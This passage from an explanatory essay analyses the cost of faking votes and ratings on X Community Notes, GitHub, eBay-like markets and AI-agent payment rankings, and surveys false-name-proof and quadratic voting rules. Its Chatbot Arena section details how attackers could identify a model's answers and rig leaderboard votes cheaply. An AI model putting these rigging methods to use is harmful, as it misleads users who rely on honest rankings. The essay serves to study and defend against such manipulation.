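If the site instead picks 1% of all users and asks them to vote, and they all do, it again gets 1,000 honest votes. The attacker now needs 100,000 accounts to have 1,000 in the sample. If only a fifth of the honest users respond, he needs 20,000. The protection therefore depends on getting votes from people who would not otherwise have voted, and it is weaker if many of them ignore the request.

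X has introduced a version of this. Anyone eligible can still rate any note, but X also asks contributors for ratings through notifications and a special feed. Its software calculates a second score from only the ratings X requested, and X doesn't display the note if the two scores differ too much. This requires nothing extra from honest contributors, and notes don't have to wait for a separate vote.

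### What detection adds

The $30.50 is the cost of beating only X's central equation, and X has other defences. It also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and may ignore their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that does badly then needs more ratings. Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but the attack would supply most of these.

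The first two defences matter most when an attacker reuses his accounts. Ten accounts that moved 20 notes in a month would cost only $1.50 per note, but they would leave a much clearer pattern. A displayed note also attracts more ratings from genuine contributors, so a bad one may soon disappear again. But Selvam and colleagues searched for the best ratings one at a time, and an attacker with a better search method might need fewer ratings.

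Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer (2010), in *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost*, calculated how many more fake ratings an attacker needs when a site detects some of them. They used a simpler system that ranks items by positive minus negative ratings. If the site catches each fake rating with probability *γ*, and honest raters make no mistakes, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *γ*) times as many. Catching half doubles the number, and catching 90% multiplies it by ten. A site would have to catch 99% to match the hundredfold increase from a 1% sample.

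Vu and colleagues also found that two sites can raise the cost of attacking either one by sharing information about the accounts they catch, since attackers with limited resources reuse accounts across sites. Detection has the advantage of burdening only attackers when it works. But attackers can adapt to it, whereas the only way they can improve their odds in a random draw is to open more accounts.

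### The market price of an account

Many sites ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone, so that each account needs a phone number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which lists code prices for more than 500 platforms, based on a year of data to July 2025. The index also cites a NATO-affiliated research centre's 2022–23 figures for what manipulators charge for fake likes and comments. ai.rud.is (2026) gives the range of prices that sellers advertise for GitHub stars.

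| What the attacker buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Phone check for an X or Instagram account | $0.10 |
| Phone check for an Amazon account | $0.12 |
| Phone check for a WhatsApp account | $1.02 |
| Average phone check with a British number | $0.10 |
| Average phone check with an American number | $0.26 |
| Average phone check with a Japanese number | $4.93 |
| One GitHub star | $0.03 to $0.85 |
| 10,000 likes on social media | €10 |
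| 200 comments on social media | €10 |

A fake like costs a tenth of a euro cent, and a fake comment costs 5 cents. In 2010, Vu and colleagues mentioned sellers paying 65 cents for each Amazon review, but writing a review takes longer than clicking "like".

These prices are much lower than the $3 that Selvam and colleagues assumed. Phone checks for ten ordinary X accounts would cost $1. X's additional requirements for raters may explain the difference, but the $3 could also be too high. According to the University of Cambridge, the better vendors use physical SIM cards, whose numbers are hard to distinguish from those of ordinary customers. If X accepted such a number, an attacker would not need their own phone plan.

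Some cheap codes don't work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Sites now block many virtual numbers, which are cheaper than real SIM cards.

Governments can also raise the price of fake accounts. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. But if a site accepts numbers from any country, manipulators can use the cheapest. For about 8 cents, someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to comment on an American election. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' numbers, so manipulators on those apps need local ones. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers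 found no such link on Facebook or Instagram.

Account age is the most expensive thing to fake. Ready-made GitHub profiles with five years of activity sell for around $5,000, according to ai.rud.is. That price covers an elaborate profile, not just its age, but it suggests that a long history is a far greater obstacle than a phone check. Established users already have that history, but honest newcomers have to wait to build it.

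### Moving an AI model up a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate each model's strength. A high rank is valuable publicity for the company that made the model.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers to estimate the cost of an attack. An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise its answers, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. Simple software could do this from the wording more than 95% of the time. Collecting the sample answers needed to build the software cost at most $2.20 per question, or $440 for the 200 questions they used.

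Without defences, a single account could cast every vote at almost no cost, so this one-off preparation would be nearly the whole cost of the attack. Chatbot Arena was less exposed because it already tried to block automated traffic and limited how fast people could vote. Its developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Defences change which part of the cost is largest. If a site allows each account at most *m* actions, and the attacker needs *N* of them, the attack costs

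(*N*/*m*, rounded up) × price of an account + *N* × price of an action + preparation.

An action here is either a vote or a question that the attacker asks without voting. The site picks the models at random, so the attacker has to ask many questions that don't lead to a vote. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, and the attacker had to ask 206,000 questions to find that many pairs containing the model. Moving the last-place model up four places took only 381 votes and 24,000 questions, because low-ranked models had received fewer votes.

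The next table applies the formula to those 206,000 actions. The account prices come from the Cambridge index and from Selvam and colleagues, and the limits are only examples.

| Defence | Accounts needed | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Login with a 10-cent account, at most 100 actions each | 2,060 | $646 |
| Login with a 10-cent account, at most 10 actions each | 20,600 | $2,500 |
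| Login with a $3 account, at most 10 actions each | 20,600 | $62,240 |

A rate limit works only with some kind of login, because otherwise an attacker can return as a new user. Requiring a login does little by itself, since one account could still perform every action. With both, an attacker needs another account each time one reaches its limit, so the two measures multiply the effort required. They place fairly little burden on honest users, who usually have an email address or phone number already and averaged only 3.5 votes each in the data. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

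CAPTCHAs add a cost to each action instead of each account. Services that solve them charge for each one, so the cost is proportional to *N*. If a solution cost a tenth of a cent, 206,000 of them would add only $206, and every honest voter would have to solve CAPTCHAs too.

A better way to raise the price of an action may be to ignore or discount votes on questions that somebody has asked before. The attacker would then need new sample answers each time, at about $2.20 per action, or $453,200 in total. But this hardly affects a company promoting its own model, because it can recognize its model's answers by checking its own records or building a hidden mark into the model's writing. Such a company probably also has the most to gain from a better rank.

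### How movable the rankings remain

An attacker can need far fewer than 206,000 actions. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that only about 1% of random pairs include any given model, so an attacker who votes only when the target appears wastes nearly all his effort. But the site estimates all the models' strengths together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. In simulations, voting on every pair shown improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. At ten votes per account, 500 votes would take 50 accounts, or $5 worth of phone checks.

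Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings were still easy to move. They used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models from the same site, under its later name, LMArena. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total, though models already near the top were harder to move.

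Larger leaderboards are safer, but Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate one grows only roughly in proportion to the number already cast. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same 2% would be 100,000 votes. If each account costs 10 cents and can cast ten votes, the accounts would cost about $1,000, plus the cost of casting the votes, which many companies would consider a small advertising budget.

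Two of the methods work with honest votes. One is to ask questions in areas where the favoured model does well, such as a particular language, and vote sincerely. This raised models by up to 15 places, and in some cases 500 questions had a noticeable effect. The other is to enter extra models that the favoured one beats more reliably than its rivals do. Ten such entries also raised models by up to 15 places, and combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

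Someone can manipulate ratings by entering extra models, which a charge for votes wouldn't stop, or by asking questions that favor a particular model, which a check for insincere voting wouldn't catch. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to different groups of questions and preventing companies from submitting many similar models at once. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

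These simulations assume that the attacker can tell which models he is voting on. In practice, the researchers' methods identified openly available models with over 80% precision, but were right only about 40–50% of the time for models that companies keep private. A real attacker would therefore waste some votes, and the site might notice him.

### Votes that cost a payment

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, have begun to buy online services for themselves, often for a cent or less. An agent choosing between unfamiliar services can check which ones other agents have paid. Each payment works as a vote that, unlike a star or a like, always costs money.

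But the cost may be tiny, because an attacker who controls both the buyer and the service pays himself and loses only the transaction fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts that fee at 1.7 cents on average in x402, the largest system for such purchases. The paper covers 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, with a median payment of 1 cent.

Ramji and colleagues propose a ranking system, Anduin, that makes an attacker spend money he can't get back. Suppose an agent already uses a translation service. Other buyers of that service can vouch for a new service by paying it, but their support counts only up to the amount they have spent on services the agent already uses. An attacker who wants $10 worth of support must therefore spend $10 on services he doesn't own. Splitting the money among a thousand fake buyers doesn't help. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score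 can never exceed what he has spent in this way.

There are three versions, which cap support differently. Suppose the agent has spent $4 on the translation service. One other buyer has spent $8 on the translation service and $8 on the new service, and another has spent $1 on each. The strict version caps total support at the agent's own $4, so the new service scores 4. The separate version caps each buyer's support at $4, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5. The pooled version gives the two buyers a combined allowance of $8, which the first buyer's spending uses up, so the score is 8.

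To compare accuracy, the researchers took 813 buyers who later tried a new service and checked how often each method had ranked that service first. They then calculated the cost of putting a fake service in first place, or among the top 25, for all 813 buyers. In the table, "similar buyers" are buyers who have paid at least one of the same services.

| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next service first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
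|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by similar buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

If services are ranked by how many payments they have received, an attacker would have to pay 12.8 million fees to take first place, because the leading service had received so many payments. Reaching the top five would cost only $7,350, and the top 25 only $310. The method is also inaccurate, since it recommends the same popular services to everyone.

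An attacker can manipulate a ranking based on how much similar buyers spend at almost no cost. He makes one tiny purchase to qualify as a similar buyer, then pays himself a large sum. The payment looks like strong evidence, but he loses only the fee.

The pooled version of Anduin is nearly as accurate as counting similar buyers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The strict version does worse because so many services reach its cap that 78% of buyers get ties. So making votes costly is not enough to make a ranking useful, and the method that works best when everyone votes honestly may work badly under attack.

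The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent over 90 days, but an attacker doesn't have to target all of them. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place in its ranking would cost $291 under the pooled version, or 2.3% of its spending. Under the version that counts similar buyers, it would cost $1.86. First place doesn't guarantee a sale, but if it brought in a twentieth of that buyer's spending, the attacker would receive about $630, more than the attack would cost under either method.

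These results also depend on the attacker not owning any service that the buyer already uses. If he ran a cheap but useful one, his fake buyers could spend their money there and he would get it back, a case Ramji and colleagues' proof does not cover. The accuracy figures also may not apply to typical buyers, because the 813 buyers are a small group out of more than 136,000, most of whom made no further payments in the month after the rankings.

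An attacker may find time harder to recover than money. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a service, instead of the amount paid, the pooled version ranked the right service first for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker would have to wait to build up such a record, however much he spent. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of the cost comparison because they had no dollar price for a day's delay.

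### When an attack breaks even

The same cost can deter one attacker and not another, because some gain more from a successful attack. A prankster who would pay up to $50 to get a silly note displayed on X would pay $30.50 but not $3,000, while a well-funded political campaign might pay either amount.

GitHub stars show how large the gap can be between the price of fake votes and the money at stake. According to ai.rud.is, the investment firm Redpoint Ventures found that start-ups had a median of 2,850 stars when they raised their first major round of funding. According to an investigation reposted by Saxena, such a round brings in $1 million to $10 million, and stars sell for as little as 6 cents each. At that price, 2,850 stars would cost $171.

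The comparison exaggerates the gain, because investors receive shares in return for their money and look at more than stars. He and colleagues also found that fake stars attract real attention for less than two months and become a liability after that. But even a small effect can make the stars worth buying. If they add one percentage point to the chance of a deal worth $100,000 to the founder, their expected value is $1,000, almost six times their cost.

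A possible penalty belongs on the other side of the test. If *p* is the increase in the chance of success and *q* is the chance of punishment, an attack pays when

*p* × gain > attack cost + *q* × penalty.

The US Federal Trade Commission can fine people $53,088 for each violation of its 2024 rule against fake social media metrics, according to the investigation that Saxena reposted. A 2% chance of one such fine would add about $1,062 to the expected cost of the stars, bringing it to $1,233, and the founder would do better not to buy them. To deter the founder by price alone, GitHub would have to charge at least 36 cents for every star, including those given honestly.

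## Can a charge stop people from voting many times?

Whether an extra vote is worth buying depends on its price and on how much it changes the result. A site can therefore also discourage people from voting many times by changing how it turns votes into a decision. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting through extra accounts, whatever everyone else does. A site with such a rule could stop looking for duplicate accounts, because nobody would have a reason to use them.

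### When extra votes are free

Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because one person with enough accounts can outvote everybody else. Conitzer and Yokoo's *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010) describes a global poll to choose the "New Seven Wonders of the World", in which people needed only an e-mail address to vote online. They could buy extra votes, but it was much cheaper to open another e-mail account and vote again.

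If extra votes are free, a false-name-proof rule that treats two options alike must flip a coin between them whenever each has at least one vote. Suppose A and B have one vote each, so each has a 50% chance. If a second vote for A raised A's chance, A's supporter would open another account and cast it. If it lowered A's chance, a genuine second supporter would do better not to vote. A's chance must therefore remain 50% at 2–1. The same reasoning applies to every further vote, so A still has only a 50% chance at 100–1.

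The exception is a unanimous vote. If every vote is for A, the rule can choose A for certain, since A's supporters have nothing to gain from extra votes. A single supporter of B can force a coin flip by voting once, but gains nothing by voting again.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) proves a version for any number of options. If a rule treats the options alike and never rewards abstaining or using extra accounts, then with some fixed probability it ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if the voters disagree. If people are choosing among ten films and all agree on the best, that film will win at most 20% of the time, because it will be in only a fifth of the random pairs.

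Limiting attackers to exact copies of their own vote doesn't help much. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On Voting Rules Satisfying False-Name-Proofness and Participation*, show that even then, no false-name-proof rule (one under which nobody gains by voting more than once) can treat all options alike, never reward abstaining and always choose a winner without using chance. They also cite a result by Fioravanti and Massó for cases where voters can choose any number of items, such as links for a front page. The result assumes that people's opinion of one link doesn't depend on which others appear. If a false-name-proof rule also makes every selection possible and gives no reason to vote insincerely, it must accept a link either as soon as one person votes for it or only if everyone does, so a site using it couldn't select links by vote count.

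### A price for each further vote

*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) examines what changes when extra votes cost something. In its main model, voters choose between two options, and each voter gains 1 if the preferred option wins and 0 if it loses. The first vote is free, because people may already have one account, and each further vote costs *c*.

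At a tie, A's chance of winning is still one half. An extra vote may now raise it, but by no more than *c*, or A's supporters would buy one. A can therefore have at most a 1/2 + *c* chance when one vote ahead, 1/2 + 2*c* when two ahead, and so on. The best rule goes right up to these limits. When both sides have at least one vote,

chance that the leader wins = min(1, 1/2 + *c* × margin).

If only one side has votes, it is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer proved that this rule is false-name-proof. They also proved that no other false-name-proof rule that treats the options alike and never rewards abstaining gives the leader a better chance at any combination of votes.

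If *c* is 0.15, the leader's chance of winning is 65% when it is one vote ahead, 80% when two ahead, 95% when three ahead and 100% when four or more ahead. Someone who buys a vote for the leader at 3–2 raises its chance from 65% to 80%. Those 15 percentage points are worth 0.15 to the buyer, which is what the vote cost.

The first vote for the losing side has an oddly large effect. A is certain to win at 2–0 but has only a 65% chance at 2–1. This does not encourage anyone to use a second account, because the dissenter cast that vote for free, so the rule only has to limit the effect of further votes.

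When *c* is zero, every contested vote ends in a coin flip, and when it is 0.5 or more, the rule is the same as majority rule. For values in between, some results are partly random, which many voters would dislike. A website could avoid holding a lottery by showing the leading item first in, say, 65% of page views.

Chance matters less as the number of voters grows. The outcome is random only if the margin is below 1/(2*c*), which means three votes or fewer when *c* is 0.15. That limit stays the same in a larger electorate, while the typical margin grows. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, then with 101 voters the margin is three or less about 31% of the time, and the minority's choice wins 6.3% of the time. With 10,001 voters, those figures fall to 3.2% and 0.6%. They fall faster if one option is clearly more popular. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the chance of choosing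 the majority's favourite approaches 100% as the electorate grows, as long as voters' preferences are independent.

They found a similar rule for three options, assuming that each option has at least one vote and voters care only whether their favourite wins. They could not find a best rule for four or more options, although a computer can search for a good one in a particular case.

### How much a voter gains from winning

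The model sets the value of winning at 1, so *c* is really the price of a vote divided by what winning is worth to the voter. If an extra vote costs 5 cents and winning is worth $1,000, *c* is 0.00005, and the rule stays partly random until the margin reaches 10,000 votes. An item that led by 900 votes to 100 would have only a 54% chance of winning. In general, the margin needed for certainty is

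value of winning / (2 × price of an extra vote).

To make a lead of 100 votes decisive, the site would have to charge $5 for each extra vote.

Large numbers of voters help much less when *c* is this small. In an evenly divided electorate, the typical margin is roughly the square root of the number of voters, so a typical margin of 10,000 would require about 100 million voters. If opinion were split 55% to 45%, 100,000 voters would be enough, but few reviews or forum posts get that many votes.

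Voters may also differ in how much they want to win. Wagman and Conitzer's results hold if *c* is the lowest cost that any voter faces, relative to the value of winning. One company that would gain $1,000 therefore forces the site to use an almost random rule, even if everyone else cares very little. If the site sets the rule for a *c* of 0.15 when the company's *c* is 0.01, the company can turn a tie into a certain win by buying four votes, spending 0.04 of the value of winning to gain 0.5 of it.

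So far, every extra vote has had the same price. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, allow the price to vary with the number bought. If each vote costs more than the one before, as in quadratic voting, the best rule is the same as if every extra vote cost as much as the first extra vote. Suppose a person's second vote costs 0.1 and the third costs 0.5. An additional vote still can't raise the leader's chance of winning by more than 0.1, because it might be somebody's second.

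Bulk discounts, however, make the rule less decisive. Suppose that a second vote costs 0.07, but one person could cast 50 votes for a total of 0.39 or 100 for 0.46. At 100–50, the leader's chance is 0.5 + 0.46 − 0.39, or 57%. If every extra vote cost 0.07, the leader would win for certain. The site has to allow for one person having cast all 100 of the leader's votes. With one vote against 50, that option would have had an 11% chance, so 99 more votes costing 0.46 must not raise its chance above 57%.

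*Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) shows that the rule still approaches majority rule if the discounts are small enough that the margin needed for certainty grows more slowly than the square root of the number of votes. Sellers of fake accounts probably offer some discount for large orders, and software makes the thousandth account cheaper to set up than the second.

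### Allies who share the cost

The rule assumes that whoever buys an extra vote pays the whole price, but everyone on the same side benefits from it. Suppose A and B have two votes each and *c* is 0.15. If both of A's supporters buy one more vote, A leads 4–2 and its chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. If they instead split the price of a single extra vote, each gains 0.15 and pays 0.075.

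Wagman and Conitzer therefore looked for a rule under which no group can gain by agreeing to buy votes and split the bill. If A has *k* supporters, each pays only *c*/*k* towards an extra vote, so the vote must not raise A's chance by more than *c*/*k*. Starting from a tie at the losing side's number of votes, the best rule adds up these smaller steps:

chance that the leader wins = min(1, 1/2 + *c*/*y* + *c*/(*y* + 1) + … + *c*/(*x* − 1)),

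where *x* is the leader's number of votes and *y* is the other side's. As before, this applies when both sides have votes. The table compares the two rules when *c* is 0.15.

| Votes | Leader's chance if voters act alone | Leader's chance if allies can share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3–2 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 4–2 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 5–2 | 95% | 66.3% |
| 6–2 | 100% | 69.3% |

The group-proof rule performs badly in large electorates. With many votes on both sides, the sum is close to *c* times the natural logarithm of *x*/*y*, so the leader's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the votes instead of the margin. If *c* is 0.1 and two thirds of a very large electorate prefer A, A has only a 57% chance. Wagman and Conitzer prove that when *c* is 0.1 and A's support is between one third and two thirds, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in the limit.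 If *c* is 0.01, it does so at least 49% of the time. To win for certain when *c* is 0.1, an option would need about 148 times as many votes as its rival, or more than 99% of the total.

Raising the charge is impractical. For a two-to-one majority to be certain of winning in a large electorate, each extra vote would have to cost 72% of what winning is worth to a voter. For a 55% to 45% majority, it would have to cost about two and a half times what winning is worth.

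This result assumes that all of an option's supporters can make a binding agreement, however many there are. But most would be tempted to let the others pay. If a site could be confident that at most 20 people would ever share costs, it could let each extra vote add at least *c*/20 to an option's chance of winning. With a *c* of 0.1, a lead of 100 votes would then be decisive in an electorate of any size, and the rule would again approach majority rule. However, a rich sponsor doesn't need anyone's agreement. One who gains as much as 1,000 ordinary voters combined would buy a vote whenever all 1,000 of them would agree to share its cost.

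Designers can also settle for a weaker guarantee. Wagman and Conitzer require that voting once be the best choice whatever other people do. *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism* (2024) requires only that extra accounts bring no benefit when everyone else votes as the theory predicts. It proposes a scheme that would meet this condition and choose the option with the highest total value to voters, but only sketches the proofs.

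A site can also accept that some people will vote more than once. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) treats the number of accounts each voter uses as random, and assumes that a site can influence this number with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. It offers a way to compare such obstacles and a statistical test for judging the result of a vote afterwards. The model suits scattered cheating better than an organised campaign, because it assumes that voters choose their number of accounts independently.

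### Sellers who buy from themselves

Marketplaces can make votes costly by accepting ratings only from people who have bought something. But a seller who buys from himself through a second account loses only the marketplace's fee, as with AI agents' payments. If the fee is 10%, a rating for a $20 item costs him $2, and he doesn't have to ship anything. If all ratings count equally, he can list an item for $1 and get the rating for 10 cents.

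Attacking a competitor this way costs a seller more than promoting himself. If he buys a rival's $20 item to give it a bad rating, he pays the rival $20 and recovers only what he can resell the item for. A rule that only buyers may rate therefore protects better against slander than against self-promotion.

Bhattacharjee and Goel (2005), in *Avoiding ballot stuffing in eBay-like reputation systems*, used a simplified model to work out how high transaction costs must be to make fake sales unprofitable. The answer depends on the reputation premium, the extra money that sellers earn from a better reputation. In a very simple version, the attack doesn't pay if

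fee per fake sale > (premium × value of future sales) / number of fake ratings needed.

An experiment by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) suggests how large the premium can be. Harvard Magazine's *Integrity Has Its Price* reports that an established eBay dealer opened seven new accounts with no apparent connection to him. He paired sets of vintage postcards of equal value, and over 12 weeks sold one of each pair under his usual name and the other through a new account. The sets sold under his usual name brought in 8.1% more on average. Zeckhauser estimates that this would raise profit by 12 to 13%.

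Suppose a new seller expects to sell $10,000 worth of goods and could get the same 8.1% premium with 100 fake ratings. The ratings would be worth $810, or $8.10 each, and he could buy them for 10 cents each. To deter him, the platform would have to charge more than $8.10 per sale. Honest sellers would pay that too, losing over 40% of the price of a $20 item. The experiment covered only one dealer and one kind of product, but even a 1% premium would make each fake rating worth $1, ten times its cost.

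The platform could instead weight each rating in proportion to the price paid, so that 100 sales at $1 would count no more than one sale at $100. With a 10% fee, the attack would stop being profitable if a seller needed more than $8,100 worth of rated sales to earn the premium. Honest sellers would pay no more than before. But someone who sold a few expensive items would quickly gain a better score than someone who had served hundreds of customers well.

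### A rating system built on Bitcoin

*Feedback Based Reputation on Top of the Bitcoin Blockchain* (Carboni, 2015) proposes a rating system in which each vote counts in proportion to its fee. It would run on Bitcoin, a digital currency with a public record of payments that many independent computers maintain. After a sale, the seller prepares a voucher that includes a voting fee, such as 3% of the price. A satisfied buyer signs the voucher, and the fee goes to the operator of the computer that adds the transaction to the public record. The seller's reputation is the sum of these fees.

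In Carboni's example, a customer pays 0.1 bitcoin for 1,000 uses of a video conversion service. The seller pays a voting fee of 0.003 bitcoin and gives the customer a bonus of 0.01, so a genuine rating costs him 0.013. If he signs the voucher himself through a second account, he gets the bonus back and loses only the 0.003 fee, so a fake rating costs him less than a quarter as much as a genuine one.

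Carboni acknowledges that sellers could buy reputation in this way and compares the expense to advertising. He notes that reputation, unlike advertising, should rest on customers' sincere opinions, and suggests giving more weight to votes from people with good reputations.

To deter self-purchase, a fee must also go to somebody else. Carboni assumes that a seller is very unlikely to collect his own voting fees, because so many computers compete to add transactions to the record. But a seller who operated one of those computers could keep his vouchers private until it was his turn to add transactions, and then collect the fees himself. The same problem would arise on any site that gave voting fees to an item's maker as a tip, because the maker could vote for his own work and get the money back.

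Free services create the opposite problem. Three per cent of a zero price is zero, so a free service would always have a reputation of zero, however much people liked it. Carboni considers a minimum fee, but the provider would then have to pay for a reputation without earning anything from the service. A volunteer who maintains free software might not be able to afford this, while a fraudster who expected to steal from users could.

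### Reimbursed voters

Voting costs the customer nothing in Carboni's scheme because of the bonus. He receives 0.01 bitcoin for signing the voucher and nothing for refusing, so he may sign even if the service was poor. (Schemes that pay for honest reports try to avoid this by not tying the payment to praise.) As a safeguard, signing counts as accepting the service, so the customer can no longer demand his money back. That should deter a customer from signing if he has lost the whole 0.1 bitcoin and expects to recover it, but someone with a minor complaint would probably take the bonus.

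Sellers can do the same on any site that charges for votes. Suppose a vote costs $1 and a customer would pay only 20 cents to support a product. If the seller refunds the dollar and adds a 50-cent gift, the customer votes. The charge still raises the seller's costs, since 100 such votes cost $150, instead of $50 if voting were free. But a paid vote is no longer evidence that the voter cared enough to spend a dollar.

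Reimbursement can make a charge harmful. Suppose that two equally good products each have 200 satisfied customers, 40 of whom would vote if voting were free, but only five of whom would vote at $1 per vote. If one maker reimburses its customers, its product might get 40 votes while the other gets five. A reader who believes that all the voters paid for themselves would conclude that the product with 40 votes is much better.

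A site can safely compensate people for their first vote if it doesn't also reward the second. Wagman and Conitzer's rules require the first vote to be free, because otherwise someone who is sure of the result wouldn't vote. Their 2014 paper suggests offsetting the effort of voting with a coupon that has no value the second time, so that it doesn't give people a reason to open more accounts.

### Traded votes

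People can also trade votes, like the groups on GitHub that star each other's projects. If ten developers do this on a site that charges 10 cents per star, each gives and receives nine stars for 90 cents. Getting nine stars from fake accounts at $3 each would cost a developer $27.90, including the charge for the stars. Trading avoids the cost of accounts, which was the largest part of the cost of attacking X.

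A site could look for pairs of users who vote for each other. The developers could get around this by forming a circle in which each stars the next few developers' projects and nobody returns a star directly. Payment records would not expose the arrangement either, because the developers don't pay each other.

If each star is worth $1 to a project's owner, only a charge above $1 per star would stop the trade in stars. That charge would also drive away most honest voters, as would one high enough to stop a paid promoter.

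## Should each further vote cost more than the last?

Honest voters seldom want more than one or two votes on a question, so a site could spare them most of the cost by making the first vote cheap and each further vote more expensive. The best-known scheme like this is quadratic voting, in which casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The credits can be money, but organisers usually give every voter the same free allowance to spread over many questions.

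The inventors of quadratic voting mainly wanted to measure how strongly people care, not to stop cheats. The scheme can measure this well if each person has only one account. If people can open several, the rising price gives them a new reason to do so.

### How a rising price measures strength of feeling

Suppose four neighbours are voting on whether to close their street to cars. Ann would give up 600 credits to have it closed, and the other three would each give up 200 to keep it open. Everyone believes one more vote would raise their side's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. An extra vote is therefore worth 6 credits to Ann and 2 to each of the others.

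If votes have a flat price of 3 credits, the others buy none. Ann gains 3 credits from every vote she buys, so she keeps buying until she is almost sure to win, even though each side has a total of 600 credits at stake.

Under quadratic voting, someone who already has *v* votes pays 2*v* + 1 for the next one, or about 2*v* when *v* is large. Ann buys a third vote for 5 credits because it is worth more than that to her, but she doesn't buy a fourth for 7. Each of the others buys one vote for 1 credit and turns down a second at 3. The result is a 3–3 tie, which reflects the equal stakes on the two sides.

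In general, if winning is worth *U* to a voter and each vote raises the chance of winning by *p*, the voter buys until 2*v* = *pU*, so

*v* = *pU*/2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to how much they care, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, proved that only a quadratic price always has this effect. They compared it with other prices of the form *v* to the power *a*. The table shows by what factor the number of votes someone buys increases if the result matters four times as much to them.

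| Price of *v* votes | Votes bought by someone who cares four times as much |
|---|---|
| *v*^1.1 | About a million times as many |
| *v*^1.5 | 16 times as many |
| *v*² | 4 times as many |
| *v*³ | Twice as many |
| *v*^11 | 1.15 times as many |

If each further vote costs about the same as the last, the person who cares most decides the outcome. Making the price rise more steeply brings the outcome closer to that of one person, one vote.

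### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that voters care only about the result, decide alone and agree on *p*. It also assumes that credits keep their value for later decisions and that people consider the distribution of credits fair. Equal allowances might meet that last condition, but money often would not, since Ann might offer 600 because she is rich, not because she cares more.

The model also implicitly gives each voter one account. A vote's price depends on how many votes the same person has already bought, so the organiser must be able to recognise that person.

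Voters probably won't all agree on *p*. Lalley and Weyl's *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) drops the assumption that they do, and lets each voter work out *p* from how everyone else is likely to vote. In the model, votes can be fractions, and each voter knows their own stake but only the distribution of other people's. Lalley and Weyl proved that the loss from wrong decisions still shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

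In equilibrium, if one side has more at stake on average, most people buy a tiny fraction of a vote, and the total stays roughly constant however many people take part. An "extremist" on the other side may then be able to outvote everyone else alone. If nobody could overturn the result, buying votes would be pointless, and people would buy fewer until somebody could. The chance that the electorate contains someone with strong enough feelings to do so is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters, so it is small in a large electorate.

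Real voters are unlikely to make these calculations, but Lalley and Weyl (2018) report that participants in laboratory experiments bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. They still advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political or corporate decisions without more trials on a smaller scale.

### What extra accounts are worth

Ten votes cost 100 credits if one account casts them all, but only 10 credits if ten accounts cast one each. In general, *V* votes spread evenly over *n* accounts cost *V*²/*n* credits.

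Splitting votes among accounts saves nothing if every vote costs 1 credit, since 1,000 votes always cost 1,000 credits. With a quadratic price, those votes cost a million credits from one account but only 1,000 credits from 1,000 accounts. An attacker with enough accounts therefore pays the flat price plus the cost of the accounts, and only people who stick to one account pay the rising price. This fits Wagman and Conitzer's finding that a rising price protects a vote no better than a flat one set at the price of the first extra vote.

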